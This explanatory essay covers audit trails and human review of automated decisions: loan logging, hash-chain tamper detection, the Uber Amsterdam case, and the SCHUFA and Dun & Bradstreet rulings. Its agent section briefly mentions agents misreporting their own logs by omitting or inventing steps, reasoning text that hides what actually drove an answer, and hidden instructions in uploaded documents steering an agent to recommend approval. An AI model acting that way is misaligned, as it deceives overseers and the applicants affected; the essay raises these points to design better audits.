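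This leaves the bank to decide who gets which rights. A cautious bank would let only the software write entries, except that a loan officer who notices a mistake would add a correction as a new entry and leave the old one in place. The vendor could read technical entries without names, and internal auditors could read everything. Entries would be deleted automatically on a schedule, and each deletion would be logged. Above all, the head of lending should not be able to delete entries, because the log may be the only evidence that managers discouraged overrides.

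Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* that external auditors may lack access to critical data, while internal auditors may have conflicts of interest. A bank that wants an independent audit should therefore settle the auditor's access to data in its contract with the vendor, before any dispute over what the logs contain.

### The record of one declined loan

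A complete record of the applicant's case has to combine data from at least four places: the credit database, the vendor's scoring server, the software officers use and the system that sends letters. The bank assigns a number to the application when it arrives, and every system attaches that number to its entries. The systems' clocks also have to be synchronized. If the vendor's server runs five minutes fast, the record could show the officer rejecting the application before the score existed.

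The table below shows what the record might contain if the bank bought its model after the Act's duties began.

| Field | Entry | Question it answers | What is lost without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Received 14 March 2028 at 09:14:07, scored at 09:14:09, opened by the officer at 10:32:40 | In what order did things happen? | Proof that the review came before the decision took effect |
| Input snapshot | Twelve monthly incomes, debts, the credit database's reply, a letter from the employer | Were the data correct when the model used them? | Errors that someone has since corrected |
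| Model version | Scoring model 4.2, with a fingerprint of its file | Does the same model return the same score? | Any chance of rerunning the case |
| Threshold version | Set 17: approve below 6%, reject above 14% | Why did this file go to a person? | The difference between a new policy and a new model |
| Score | 11% probability of default over the term of the loan | Did the officer follow the system? | The override rate |
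| What the reviewer saw | Screen layout 9: score, total debts, average income, a warning about irregular income | Could the officer have noticed the parental leave? | The difference between ignoring a fact and never seeing it |
| Time spent | File open for 4 minutes 12 seconds | Was there time for a real review? | Signs of automatic approval |
| Action | Declined by officer 0382 | Who decided, and with what authority? | Someone to question |
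| Reason | "Income too irregular" | Did the officer have grounds beyond the score? | A way to check the grounds against the data |
| Notice sent | Letter template 6, sent at 10:41:15 | Did the bank tell the applicant about her rights? | Proof that it did |

An auditor who reads these fields together can find out what went wrong. The snapshot includes a letter from the employer confirming that the applicant returned from parental leave in January. The screen showed the officer an average income and a warning, but neither the letter nor the monthly figures. The officer's reason matches what was on the screen. The bank needs to change the screen layout. Retraining the officer would not help much, since another officer would see the same screen and probably make the same decision. Without the field for what the reviewer saw, the auditor would most likely have blamed the officer for overlooking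 a letter in the file.

The snapshot has to contain the values themselves. Many systems would store only a link to the customer's database entry, which takes less storage, but the link leads to the current values. If a clerk corrects a wrong debt in April, an auditor who follows the link in May will see the corrected figure and be unable to make sense of a score based on the old one.

With the snapshot and the model file, the auditor can run the model again and check that it returns the recorded 11%. If it returns 8% instead, either the snapshot is incomplete or a different model was running that morning. The log of model versions also records the date of each change and shows whether the vendor had planned it. This evidence helps in judging when retraining becomes a substantial modification, although it can't settle the legal question.

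Some fields, such as how long a file was open, are easy to misread. The officer may have had the file open for four minutes while talking to a colleague, or may have spent another ten minutes on the phone with the employer after closing it. Times are more informative across many files. If an officer decides 300 files in a month and the median time is 35 seconds, a supervisor has reason to ask how much the officer read.

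Recorded reasons have a similar weakness. A menu of ten standard reasons makes them easy to count, but a busy officer may just click the first one that fits. Free text gives an auditor more information, but officers may include details the bank shouldn't keep, such as a remark about the applicant's difficult pregnancy. A workable form might combine a short menu with one line of text and a reminder to leave out health information.

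The record also contains data about the officer. An employer could use the recorded times and override rates to monitor employees closely, and in Germany a works council has a say in technical systems that allow this. According to VDE's summary, the international draft includes user IDs in the log only where privacy permits. The bank in the example identifies the officer by a number, 0382, and could keep the list of names with internal audit so that a branch manager can't use the log to rank staff by speed. Such a ranking would push officers to rush their reviews, which is the problem the log is supposed to help detect.

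### Detecting altered entries

If the applicant sues, someone at the bank may be tempted to improve the record, for example by changing 4 minutes to 24. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. A hash function H turns data of any length into a number of fixed length, which serves as a fingerprint. With a good function, such as SHA-256, changing a single character produces a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second record with the same one. Each entry in the chain stores

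h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

so each fingerprint depends on the current record and on the fingerprint before it, and through that on all earlier records.

A toy function shows how this works. Let H(a, r) be the remainder when 7a + 13r is divided by 101, and start with h(0) = 0. Three records with the values 52, 11 and 30 then give:

- h(1) = remainder of 676 = 70
- h(2) = remainder of 7 × 70 + 13 × 11 = 633, which is 27
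- h(3) = remainder of 7 × 27 + 13 × 30 = 579, which is 74

Suppose someone changes the second record from 11 to 15. An auditor recomputes its fingerprint and gets the remainder of 685, which is 79. The stored value is 27, so the auditor can tell the entry was altered. If the forger also replaces 27 with 79, the second entry passes the check but the third fails, because its fingerprint should now be the remainder of 943, which is 34, and the log still contains 74.

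The forger can replace that too. Anyone who can write to the whole log can recompute every fingerprint after the altered record, and a computer does this for millions of entries in seconds. The chain is then consistent again, and the auditor can detect the change only with an earlier copy of a fingerprint, stored where the forger could not reach it. In the example, a note kept outside the bank showing that h(3) was 74 is enough to expose the new value of 34.

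Cutting entries from the end is even easier. If the bank makes 8,000 entries in a day and someone removes the last 50, the remaining 7,950 still form a valid chain, since no later entry depends on the missing ones. The remedy is again to keep a copy elsewhere. The bank could send the number of entries and the latest fingerprint to an outside auditor every night. A SHA-256 fingerprint is 32 bytes, so a year of nightly fingerprints takes up less than 12 kilobytes. Changes made to entries before the next nightly copy would still go undetected, and a bank that worries about this can send a copy every hour. Write-once storage, in which even an administrator can't delete a file before a set date, adds protection.

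Outside copies of the chain can't reveal an event that the system never logged, because the chain looks complete without it. To find a skipped application, the auditor has to compare the log with an independent record. Gaps in the application numbers are one clue, but the credit database may be a better one because its operator keeps its own list of queries. If that list shows that the bank asked about the applicant on 14 March and the log has no such application, the log is incomplete. ISO/IEC's draft includes a clause on monitoring the logging component for anomalies, which could catch such a failure on the day it happens.

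Hash chains also complicate deletion. Once the bank erases an old record, as data protection law may require, nobody can recompute its fingerprint, and the chain appears broken at that point. The bank can avoid this by chaining fingerprints of the records in place of the records themselves:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), d(i)), where d(i) = H(record i, s(i))

Here s(i) is a random number stored with the record. When the retention period ends, the bank deletes both the record and s(i) but keeps d(i), so the chain can still be checked. Without the random number, someone who knew most of an applicant's details could try every plausible income until the fingerprint matched. In write-once storage, a lock that lasts longer than the retention period makes lawful deletion impossible.

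Even an unbroken chain doesn't prove that the entries were true. prEN 18229-1 defines integrity as accuracy and completeness, but a hash chain shows only that entries haven't changed since the system wrote them. If the officer typed a false reason, the chain will preserve it. Kim and colleagues borrow a distinction from business accounting between an audit, which checks records against the activities they describe, and assurance, which also examines the processes that produce the records, for example by interviewing employees and observing how they work. Their prototype includes questions for each group involved with a system, and they tried it on a document-tagging tool at a private firm and a housing allocation tool at a public agency. In the bank, talking to three loan officers might reveal that everyone picks "income too irregular" because it is at the top of the menu.

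### What language models and agents add

The record above is for a model that takes a fixed set of numbers and returns a score. Suppose the bank replaces that model with an agent, a program in which a large language model chooses a series of steps and carries them out with other software. The agent reads the applicant's payslips, queries the credit database, looks up the bank's lending policy and drafts a recommendation for the officer.

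The input snapshot now has to include the prompt, which is all the text the model received. Some of it comes from the applicant, and some is standing instructions from the vendor or the bank. Adding one sentence to these instructions, such as "treat gaps in income with caution", can change many recommendations even if the model stays the same. The bank should therefore give its instructions version numbers, as it does with its thresholds.

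The log also needs the passages the agent retrieved. If the agent relied on a lending policy from 2026 that the bank has since replaced, its recommendation may be reasonable but wrong. For each call to another program, the record should contain the exact request and the reply. An agent that queries the credit database with the wrong date of birth may receive a stranger's debts, and its recommendation will look convincing because those debts are real. Uploaded documents can also contain hidden text that instructs the model to recommend approval. The ISO/IEC draft's triggers for user requests, their outcomes and potential attacks cover part of this, but the draft has no separate trigger heading for retrieved documents or calls to other programs.

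Separate log entries are of limited use if nobody can tell which step influenced which. To record these links, *PROV-AGENT* (Souza et al., 2025) extends an existing web standard for recording the origin of data to cover agents' prompts, responses and decisions. An auditor who discovers the wrong date of birth can then trace every conclusion that depended on it. The logging software should also sit outside the agent, at the point where the agent's requests pass to other programs, because an agent that writes its own log can leave things out or describe a step it never took.

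Model updates are harder to track when the bank rents a language model over the internet. The vendor may offer a general name that always points to its newest model. If the bank uses that name, its agent can change overnight without any action by the bank. Requesting a specific version prevents this until the vendor retires that version, after which the bank can no longer rerun old cases on it.

Rerunning a model on the same input may not reproduce its output. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent the same prompt to a Qwen3 model 1,000 times, with randomness set to zero, and received 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens (word fragments) and then diverged. The main cause was that servers process requests in groups whose size depends on how busy the server is. The group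 size affects the order of the calculations, which leads to tiny rounding differences. When the researchers rewrote the relevant software, all 1,000 answers were the same, but processing was slower.

An auditor therefore can't treat a different recommendation on the second run as evidence of tampering, and the bank has to store the original output because it can't count on generating it again. The auditor can still use repeated runs to check how stable the recommendation was. If the agent recommends rejection in 98 of 100 runs on the applicant's file, the recommendation was stable, but if it does so in only 55, the recommendation depended largely on chance, and the officer should have known that.

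Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but a bank that stores this text as the reason for a decision may not be recording the real one. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) slipped hints into questions and looked at cases in which a hint had changed the model's answer. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning only 25% of the time on average, and in DeepSeek R1's 39%. Later models may do better, but an auditor should treat the reasoning as another output and test it against the inputs. For example, if the text cites high debts, the auditor can remove them from the input and run the model again. If the recommendation stays the same, the debts were probably not the reason.

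These logs contain far more personal data than a list of scores. A payslip can reveal union membership or a religious tax, and an agent that passes along the whole conversation at each of twelve steps may copy the payslip into the log twelve times. To delete it, the bank has to find every copy. It is safer to store the document once, under its own number, and have each step refer to that number. The bank can then erase one file and keep the sequence of steps, although it must also check whether the agent quoted the payslip in its own answers.

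## Uber's dismissed drivers and the test of meaningful human intervention

The ride-hailing company Uber lost a lawsuit in Amsterdam in April 2023 largely because it lacked the evidence that a good audit trail provides. Three drivers had lost their accounts after software flagged them for fraud. Uber argued that employees had reviewed the flags, but it could not show the court what difference their review had made.

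The main issue in the case was Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts fully automated decisions, including those based on profiling, that have legal or similarly significant effects on people. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate or predict traits such as someone's reliability or performance at work. A firm may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must also let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the result. The article doesn't apply if an employee really made the decision, so firms have a strong reason to argue that one did.

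### The fraud signal and the two employees

The lawsuit began after Uber told four drivers that it had deactivated their accounts for fraud and that the decisions were final. Its messages to three of them gave no details of the alleged fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber said that a program called ERAF first looked for fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of its operational risk team then decided. Under internal protocols, they had to consider other facts and circumstances as well as the software's findings before they confirmed or ruled out fraud. *March 2021*, WageIndicator's summary of the first ruling, adds that the two employees had to be unanimous.

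This process looks more careful than the loan officer's review in the bank example. Suppose each employee notices 60% of wrongful flags. If they work independently, both will miss a wrongful flag only 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). If the second employee sees the first one's conclusion and usually agrees, that rate rises towards the 40% that one employee would miss alone. If both approve flags out of habit, the second approval adds no protection.

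The Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's account in March 2021, but the Court of Appeal rejected it for three of the four drivers on 4 April 2023. The Court of Appeal found that Uber had profiled them and that the decisions had legal and significant effects, since the drivers lost their contracts and could no longer earn money through the app. Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the outcome, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or heard their side.

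According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, nothing showed that investigations by the risk team in Kraków were much more than "a purely symbolic act". The court also had no examples or figures for drivers whose accounts the team had restored or closed based on a conversation with them after a temporary block.

The fourth driver lost on this point. Uber stated that it had interviewed this driver before the deactivation, and nobody disputed it. The court considered that enough to make real human intervention plausible.

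Uber had not shown that its Kraków employees considered the other three files, and that was enough for the judges, who did not need to establish that the employees had ignored them. A firm whose reviewers work carefully but keep no record of it is therefore in much the same legal position as one whose reviewers approve every decision without checking it.

Uber had also refused to tell the drivers about the automated decision-making, arguing that fraudsters or competitors could exploit its trade secrets. The court rejected this argument for the same three drivers. It issued three rulings that day on Uber and its competitor Ola. Metikoš (2023) notes in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that the court largely granted the drivers' requests for information.

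### Penalties, a fine and a new lawsuit

Uber did not fully comply. In October 2023 the District Court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties in the cases of two drivers, one from Britain and one from Portugal, plus €4,000 for each further day it failed to comply, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). Uber still maintained that human teams had reviewed the decisions, Personnel Today reported.

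A much larger penalty followed in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French authority that worked on the case, traces the fine to a complaint that a French human rights group filed in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The fine covers temporary deactivations for suspected fraud and temporary or permanent ones for low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found no human intervention in these cases, so it did not have to judge the quality of any review. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) dates the conduct to 2018–2022. The fine would have paid for 3,300 full-time reviewers for those five years, assuming each cost €50,000 a year.

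Uber says its current policies include human review, according to DutchNews' *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (2026). The company plans to appeal, Sterling reports in Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

The foundation WIE International has brought a collective action over two other automated processes, which set each driver's pay for a trip and choose which driver gets it. Human review would be much harder to add to these processes. The Kraków team could spend an hour on a deactivation, but passengers won't wait for two employees to agree on a driver. If the court decides that Article 22 covers these processes, Uber will probably have to argue that automation is necessary for its contracts with drivers.

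### From a person in the process to a meaningful review

Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing but does not define human involvement. Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, a firm cannot escape the article just by having someone press a button, although a literal reading of "solely" would allow it. In its 2019 summary of the guidelines, the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, said that reviewers must not routinely apply the system's recommendation and that their involvement must be more than a token gesture.

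Suppose fraud software flags a driver because his phone reported two distant locations within a minute. He may have faked his location to collect fares for trips he never made, or his phone may be faulty. An employee receives the file.

The employee first needs the authority to clear the driver. A job description can grant this authority, but it has little effect if managers question every cleared flag. Reviewers must also be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding the system, according to the regulator's advice in Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019).

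An employee who thinks two phone locations recorded within a minute prove fraud has no reason to use their authority to overturn a dismissal. To judge the evidence competently, they need to know that some phones produce such readings without any fraud, how often the rule is wrong, and what this kind of fraud usually looks like in the data.

Even a competent employee can't tell fraud from a fault by looking only at the two locations. The relevant facts include the phone model, the passenger's receipt and the driver's explanation, which helps explain why contact with the drivers mattered so much in Amsterdam. Reviewers who see only the data that triggered the flag can do little more than repeat the software's analysis. They can also obtain new facts without an interview. For example, a passenger's confirmation that the trip took place might clear the driver.

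The employee then has to consider the case before the decision takes effect. An employee with full authority, good training and a complete file may still approve a deactivation after five seconds because 200 more are waiting in the queue.

Finally, the firm needs evidence of all this, because the GDPR requires it to demonstrate compliance. The fields in the bank's record for what the reviewer saw, the time spent and the reason would supply much of it. Figures across many cases help too. Suppose 5% of fraud flags are wrong and reviewers notice half of those, so that they clear 2.5% of flagged drivers. The chance that they clear nobody is then about 8% in 100 cases and about 0.05% in 300. A firm that reports 300 reviews and no cleared drivers would have to show that its software is almost never wrong, or accept that its reviewers probably aren't reviewing the flags. Under the 2019 advice, too,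 decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't demonstrate that they assessed its outputs.

### How British law differs

Britain has written meaningful human involvement into law, but has also made purely automated decisions easier to justify. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles came into force on 5 February 2026 and do not apply retroactively, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

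| | EU, Article 22 | Britain, since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When is a decision solely automated? | The article gives no definition; official guidelines treat token review as no review | When there is no meaningful human involvement, taking into account how far the decision depends on profiling |
| May a firm take significant decisions this way? | Only for a contract, under a law or with explicit consent | Generally yes, with tighter limits for sensitive data, such as health data |
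| What can the person demand? | Human intervention and a chance to give a view and contest the decision; other articles cover information | The same, and information about the decision |
| Who can refine the test? | Courts | Courts, and ministers through regulations that Parliament must approve |

Under the British rules, a platform could deactivate a driver without prior review. It would need another lawful basis for using the data, and would have to tell the driver, hear objections and offer human intervention afterwards. That intervention would not make the original decision a human one. The ICO's draft guidance on the new articles, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), explains that meaningful involvement must come before the firm applies the decision to the person, while the reviewer can still change it.

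Under the draft, reviewers should also have authority and training and pay attention to the relevant data, and there should be a record of how they were involved. They should meet all the draft's criteria in every case, so ad hoc spot checks aren't enough. If a bank has officers check a tenth of its automated rejections, the other nine tenths remain solely automated. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as involvement either.

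The draft's list of criteria, which is not exhaustive, does not include contact with the person. In one of its examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness, and a human resources manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The regulator regards the manager's involvement as meaningful. The example does not mention whether the manager asked why the employee was late, which the Amsterdam court might have considered relevant.

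The draft dates from 31 March 2026. It will inform a statutory code of practice, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). But the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still described the regulator's guidance on the subject as forthcoming. Ministers could also override parts of the draft, because the Act lets them specify when involvement does or doesn't count as meaningful.

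The same Act contains a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. Under that test, Uber's dismissals would not have counted as entirely automated even if its Kraków team had never opened a file.

### The proposed change to Article 22

The EU may loosen Article 22 of the GDPR. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR and other digital laws to cut firms' compliance costs (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). It would recast Article 22 as a list of the conditions under which firms may make solely automated decisions. The conditions would still be a contract, a law or explicit consent, but a firm could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made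 it.

The proposed wording would help a platform in Uber's position. Today, a driver can argue that the company did not need to let software decide because it employed a risk team. That argument would then fail, and the dispute would shift to whether deactivation itself was necessary for the contract and whether the driver could obtain human intervention afterwards.

The existing Article 22 applies until the member states and the European Parliament agree on the proposed changes. The member states agreed their position on the package on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), and must now negotiate with the Parliament. Members of the Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the GDPR changes, by the count in GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*.

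### A human decision for every deactivation

The EU has moved in the opposite direction for platform workers. The Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, requires a person to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Unlike Article 22, this rule has no exception for contracts or consent. It also protects self-employed workers, which is how platforms often classify drivers and couriers. The temporary blocks behind the Dutch fine would be unlawful under the directive even if a person reviewed them the next morning, so platforms that want to block accounts overnight will need staff on duty to make the decision.

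The directive separately requires general oversight of the system. Platforms must evaluate the effects of their automated decisions on workers at least every two years, with the involvement of workers' representatives. They must employ enough people for this task and ensure that they have the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions. Platforms may not dismiss or discipline these people for doing their job. According to the EDPS account, the Polish employment advisers, whose managers discouraged overrides, had no such protection.

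Human review is a separate right that workers can use after a decision. A worker can ask for an explanation and discuss the facts with a competent contact person. If the platform suspends or closes an account, it must give written reasons no later than the day the suspension or closure takes effect. The worker can then request a review, and the platform has two weeks to send a precise and substantiated reply. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation. A driver whose only explanation is the word "fraud" could therefore demand reasons and a reply without first going to court.

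These rights depend on national laws, which member states had to pass by 2 December 2026. All but four missed the deadline, according to Stawiska's *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (2026). The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, counted three countries that had passed laws: Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. About half of the other 24 were debating bills. The fourth country appears to be Lithuania, which Haász (2026) lists with those three in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*.

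Germany was among the countries late to put the directive into national law. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) reports that the Bundesrat, which represents the federal states, had seen an "urgent need for action" and pressed the government for a draft bill. The delay matters because a directive generally does not bind private companies until national law implements it. If an app closes a Berlin driver's account now, the driver can invoke Article 22 of the GDPR, which applies directly, but not the directive's stricter rule.

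### Whether a nominal reviewer protects anyone

The directive requires a human decision, but employees could still confirm whatever the software suggests, as in Kraków. Critics argue that such a requirement can be worse than none. Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), examined 41 policies and concluded that people generally can't perform the oversight these policies expect of them. The policies then make faulty systems look acceptable, because a person is supposedly there to catch the errors. Green would instead require agencies to show, before they adopt a system, that it suits the task and that the planned oversight works.

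A nominal reviewer can also take the blame for the company. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that takes the force of a crash. If a wrongly dismissed driver wins in court, the company can blame the two employees who signed, although it wrote their protocols and set their workload.

The problem appears to extend beyond Uber. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to organisations implementing meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

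Defenders of the legal requirement can reply that courts and regulators don't have to accept a firm's claim that its human review was meaningful. The Court of Appeal heard about two employees, internal protocols and a duty to look beyond the software, but still asked what the employees had changed. Uber couldn't answer, so the review gave it no protection under Article 22. A firm that knows this has a financial reason to make its reviews meaningful, which it wouldn't have if an employee's sign-off were always enough.

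That reply is convincing for cases that reach a court, but few do, and they take years. The French complaint of 2020 led to a fine for automated deactivations only in 2026, and drivers need an income in the meantime. The tests Green proposes would catch weak oversight earlier, though somebody would have to pay for them and decide what counts as a pass.

Courts may also find it harder to judge a firm that has learned to document its reviews. Uber's interview with the fourth driver made human intervention plausible, but it did not prove that anything the driver said could have saved the account. To find out, a court would need to know how many interviewed drivers got their accounts back, and whether the interviewers could recognise a faulty phone.

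## The SCHUFA and Dun and Bradstreet rulings and the explanation a firm owes

Uber ran the fraud software and employed the people who reviewed its flags, so the drivers knew which company was responsible for the decision. Borrowers often deal with two companies. In Germany, the private credit agency SCHUFA calculates a score and sends it to a bank, and the bank refuses the loan. SCHUFA holds data on more than 68 million people, according to Huertas's *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*. Banks used to refer refused borrowers to SCHUFA, which replied that it only supplied a probability and that the bank had made the decision (Hubrig, *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, 2026).

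Two rulings by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) have made that reply harder to give. In SCHUFA (December 2023), the court decided when producing a score is itself an automated decision. In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (February 2025), it decided what the company behind such a decision has to explain.

### When a score counts as a decision

*OQ v Land Hessen* (CJEU, 2023) began when a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and the general method but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. When Hesse's data protection commissioner declined to intervene, the woman sued, and the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether Article 22 of the GDPR could apply to the score itself.

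The CJEU read the word "decision" in Article 22 broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA calculated the score automatically. The article also requires a significant effect, and the Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. The CJEU concluded that producing a score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

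The court's main argument was that if the score were only a preparatory step, the borrower might have no way to learn how SCHUFA calculated it. She could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have made an automated decision. The bank would have to explain its refusal, but it generally doesn't have that information.

Oddly, this solution means that whether SCHUFA's calculation falls under Article 22 depends on what other firms do with the result. The same score can be an automated decision if the bank receiving it always follows it, but only information if the bank treats it as one factor among many. SCHUFA can't tell from its own records how a bank uses the score.

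Authorisation by law is the most important Article 22 exception for credit agencies, because borrowers often have no contract with them. The Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about the German provision then in force, because it regulated how firms use scores, not how agencies produce them. A new provision, Section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, took effect on 20 November 2026. According to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the consumer federation vzbv, Section 37a is the first comprehensive statutory basis for scoring in Germany, but people still have to enforce their individual rights under the GDPR.

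### The bank that believes its staff decide

Suppose the bank in the loan example buys its default probabilities from a credit agency, and a loan officer signs every refusal. In one year, 2,000 applicants have default probabilities above 14%, and officers approve 30 of them. The bank has refused 98.5% of these applicants, which resembles the "almost all cases" in the SCHUFA ruling, so the agency has probably made an automated decision about each of them. The officers' signatures may not protect the bank either if their review, like Uber's, doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

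But a high refusal rate doesn't prove that the officers rely on the score. The same unpaid debts that raise the score would worry an officer who had never seen it. The bank can separate these effects by giving officers a random sample of the files without scores. If they refuse 70% of these applicants instead of 98.5%, the score changes the outcome for more than a quarter of them. If they refuse 97%, they nearly always reach the same result without the score, which supports the bank's claim that they decide.

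The position is simpler if the bank runs a vendor's model on its own computers, because one company then both calculates the score and decides on the loan. The bank would have to explain an automated refusal itself, and it needs information from the vendor to do so. If its contract gives it no right to that information, it may owe applicants an explanation it can't produce.

### Who has to prove that the score mattered

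After the SCHUFA ruling, refused borrowers had to show, without access to the bank's files, how much weight the bank gave to a score. German courts disagreed about how to deal with this. The higher regional court in Nuremberg (OLG Nürnberg, 2025) put the burden of proof on the borrower and did not require the credit agency to supply the missing facts, since the agency can't see how the bank used the score either. That fairly describes what the agency knows, but the ruling left the borrower with little chance of winning.

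On 21 October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, chose a more generous rule. SCHUFA had sent the claimant a letter with a table of his scores from the previous twelve months. According to *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026), the estimated probability that he would meet his obligations ranged from 2.13% to 22.43% in replies to the same bank, and SCHUFA did not explain the variation in its letter.

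Under the new rule, a claimant must show that the agency sent a score to a firm and that the firm, or an affiliated company, made an adverse decision at around the same time. The court then presumes that the decision rested mainly on the score unless the agency rebuts this. SCHUFA's side pointed out that banking law requires banks to assess creditworthiness themselves. The judges replied that this duty does not show how much weight the score has in practice. For the same reason, a bank's written policy that officers make the final decision would presumably be weak evidence.

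An agency that wants to rebut the presumption needs evidence from the banks that use its scores, such as override rates or the results of decisions made without scores. Agencies therefore have a reason to demand these records in their contracts, and a bank that keeps no audit trail could not provide them.

SCHUFA still won its appeal. The Dresden appeal court had ordered SCHUFA to explain the score whether or not it had harmed the claimant. The Federal Court of Justice rejected that approach and sent four cases back to Dresden for a new hearing, as reported in ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026). One open question is whether SCHUFA sends its "base score" to anyone but the person concerned. If it doesn't, nobody can have refused a contract because of that score, and SCHUFA doesn't have to explain how it calculated the score.

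Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (VwGH) took a similar view in a 2026 decision, reaffirming that a merely possible disadvantage does not create a right to learn the logic of a score.

Hubrig praises the presumption but objects that people can learn how the calculation works only after it has hurt them. Someone who plans to apply for a loan next year can't find out now which factor to improve. They can at least request their stored data and have errors corrected, because the general right of access to personal data does not depend on an automated decision. But the data won't show them that, for example, a second credit card lowers their score more than a late phone bill.

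### A refused phone contract worth €10 a month

In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused the applicant a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". Despite the refusal, the information it gave her, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good.

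A court in Vienna appointed an expert to work out what information the agency owed her. The expert's list included the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. To let her check this information, the expert also called for scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

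The CJEU, however, held that she had a genuine right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and it must show which of her data the agency used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard, and the complexity of the model does not excuse the agency from explaining it.

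The loan example shows why a formula can be complete and still be of little use. Suppose the bank's model estimates the default probability p as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = −3 + d + 0.125m

Here d is the applicant's debt as a share of her yearly income, and m is the number of months in the past year when her income was unusually low. She has d = 0.41 and m = 4, so z = −2.09 and p is 11%. Few applicants could work out from this what counted against them, even though the model has only two factors.

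Most applicants would find it easier to understand what would have changed the result. Without the four low months, her score would have been 7%. If she had paid off all her debts instead, it would have been 7.6%. Neither change would have been enough, because the bank automatically approves only applicants who score below 6%. With steady income and debts below about 25% of her yearly income, she would have received the loan without a review. The CJEU suggested that a national court could find it sufficiently transparent to explain how different data would have changed the result.

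The explanation must also match the calculation the agency actually made. If the phone operator received a worse assessment than the one the agency showed the applicant, the agency has to explain the difference. Applying this reasoning to SCHUFA's letter, the German judges held that a table of ratings between "++" and "–" would not be enough for an automated decision. SCHUFA would also have to explain how it arrives at the ratings, how it weights the types of data and why scores for the same person differ so widely. However, the judges found no right under the GDPR to information on how scientifically reliable the scoring model is, such as how often estimates like an 11% score are wrong.

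PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* describes a later ruling by the Wiesbaden court about a consumer who had a score of 85.96% and did not get a loan. The court found that SCHUFA had failed to explain the factors and weights behind the score, and it required the data protection authority to enforce disclosure.

### Trade secrets

Credit agencies have long argued that a full explanation would reveal their models. The regional court in Bayreuth (LG Bayreuth, 2025) noted that German case law since 2014 had treated the algorithms and weights as trade secrets. An Austrian law went further and generally excluded access to personal data if that access would reveal a trade secret.

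The CJEU held that EU law rules out such a general exclusion. A company that considers information secret has to give it to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests in the individual case and decides whether to order full, partial or no disclosure. The company no longer decides alone, but the applicant may never see the material. The authority also needs people who can understand it.

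The concern about secrecy is sometimes legitimate. The formula in the loan example contains three numbers that a competitor wouldn't know. If three applicants with suitably different data pooled their exact inputs and scores, a competent student could calculate those numbers. Real models have more factors, but an agency also sends out far more letters. A court could reduce this risk by letting the agency state ranges, such as "debts below about a quarter of your income", and withhold exact coefficients.

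### Explanations when a person makes the final decision

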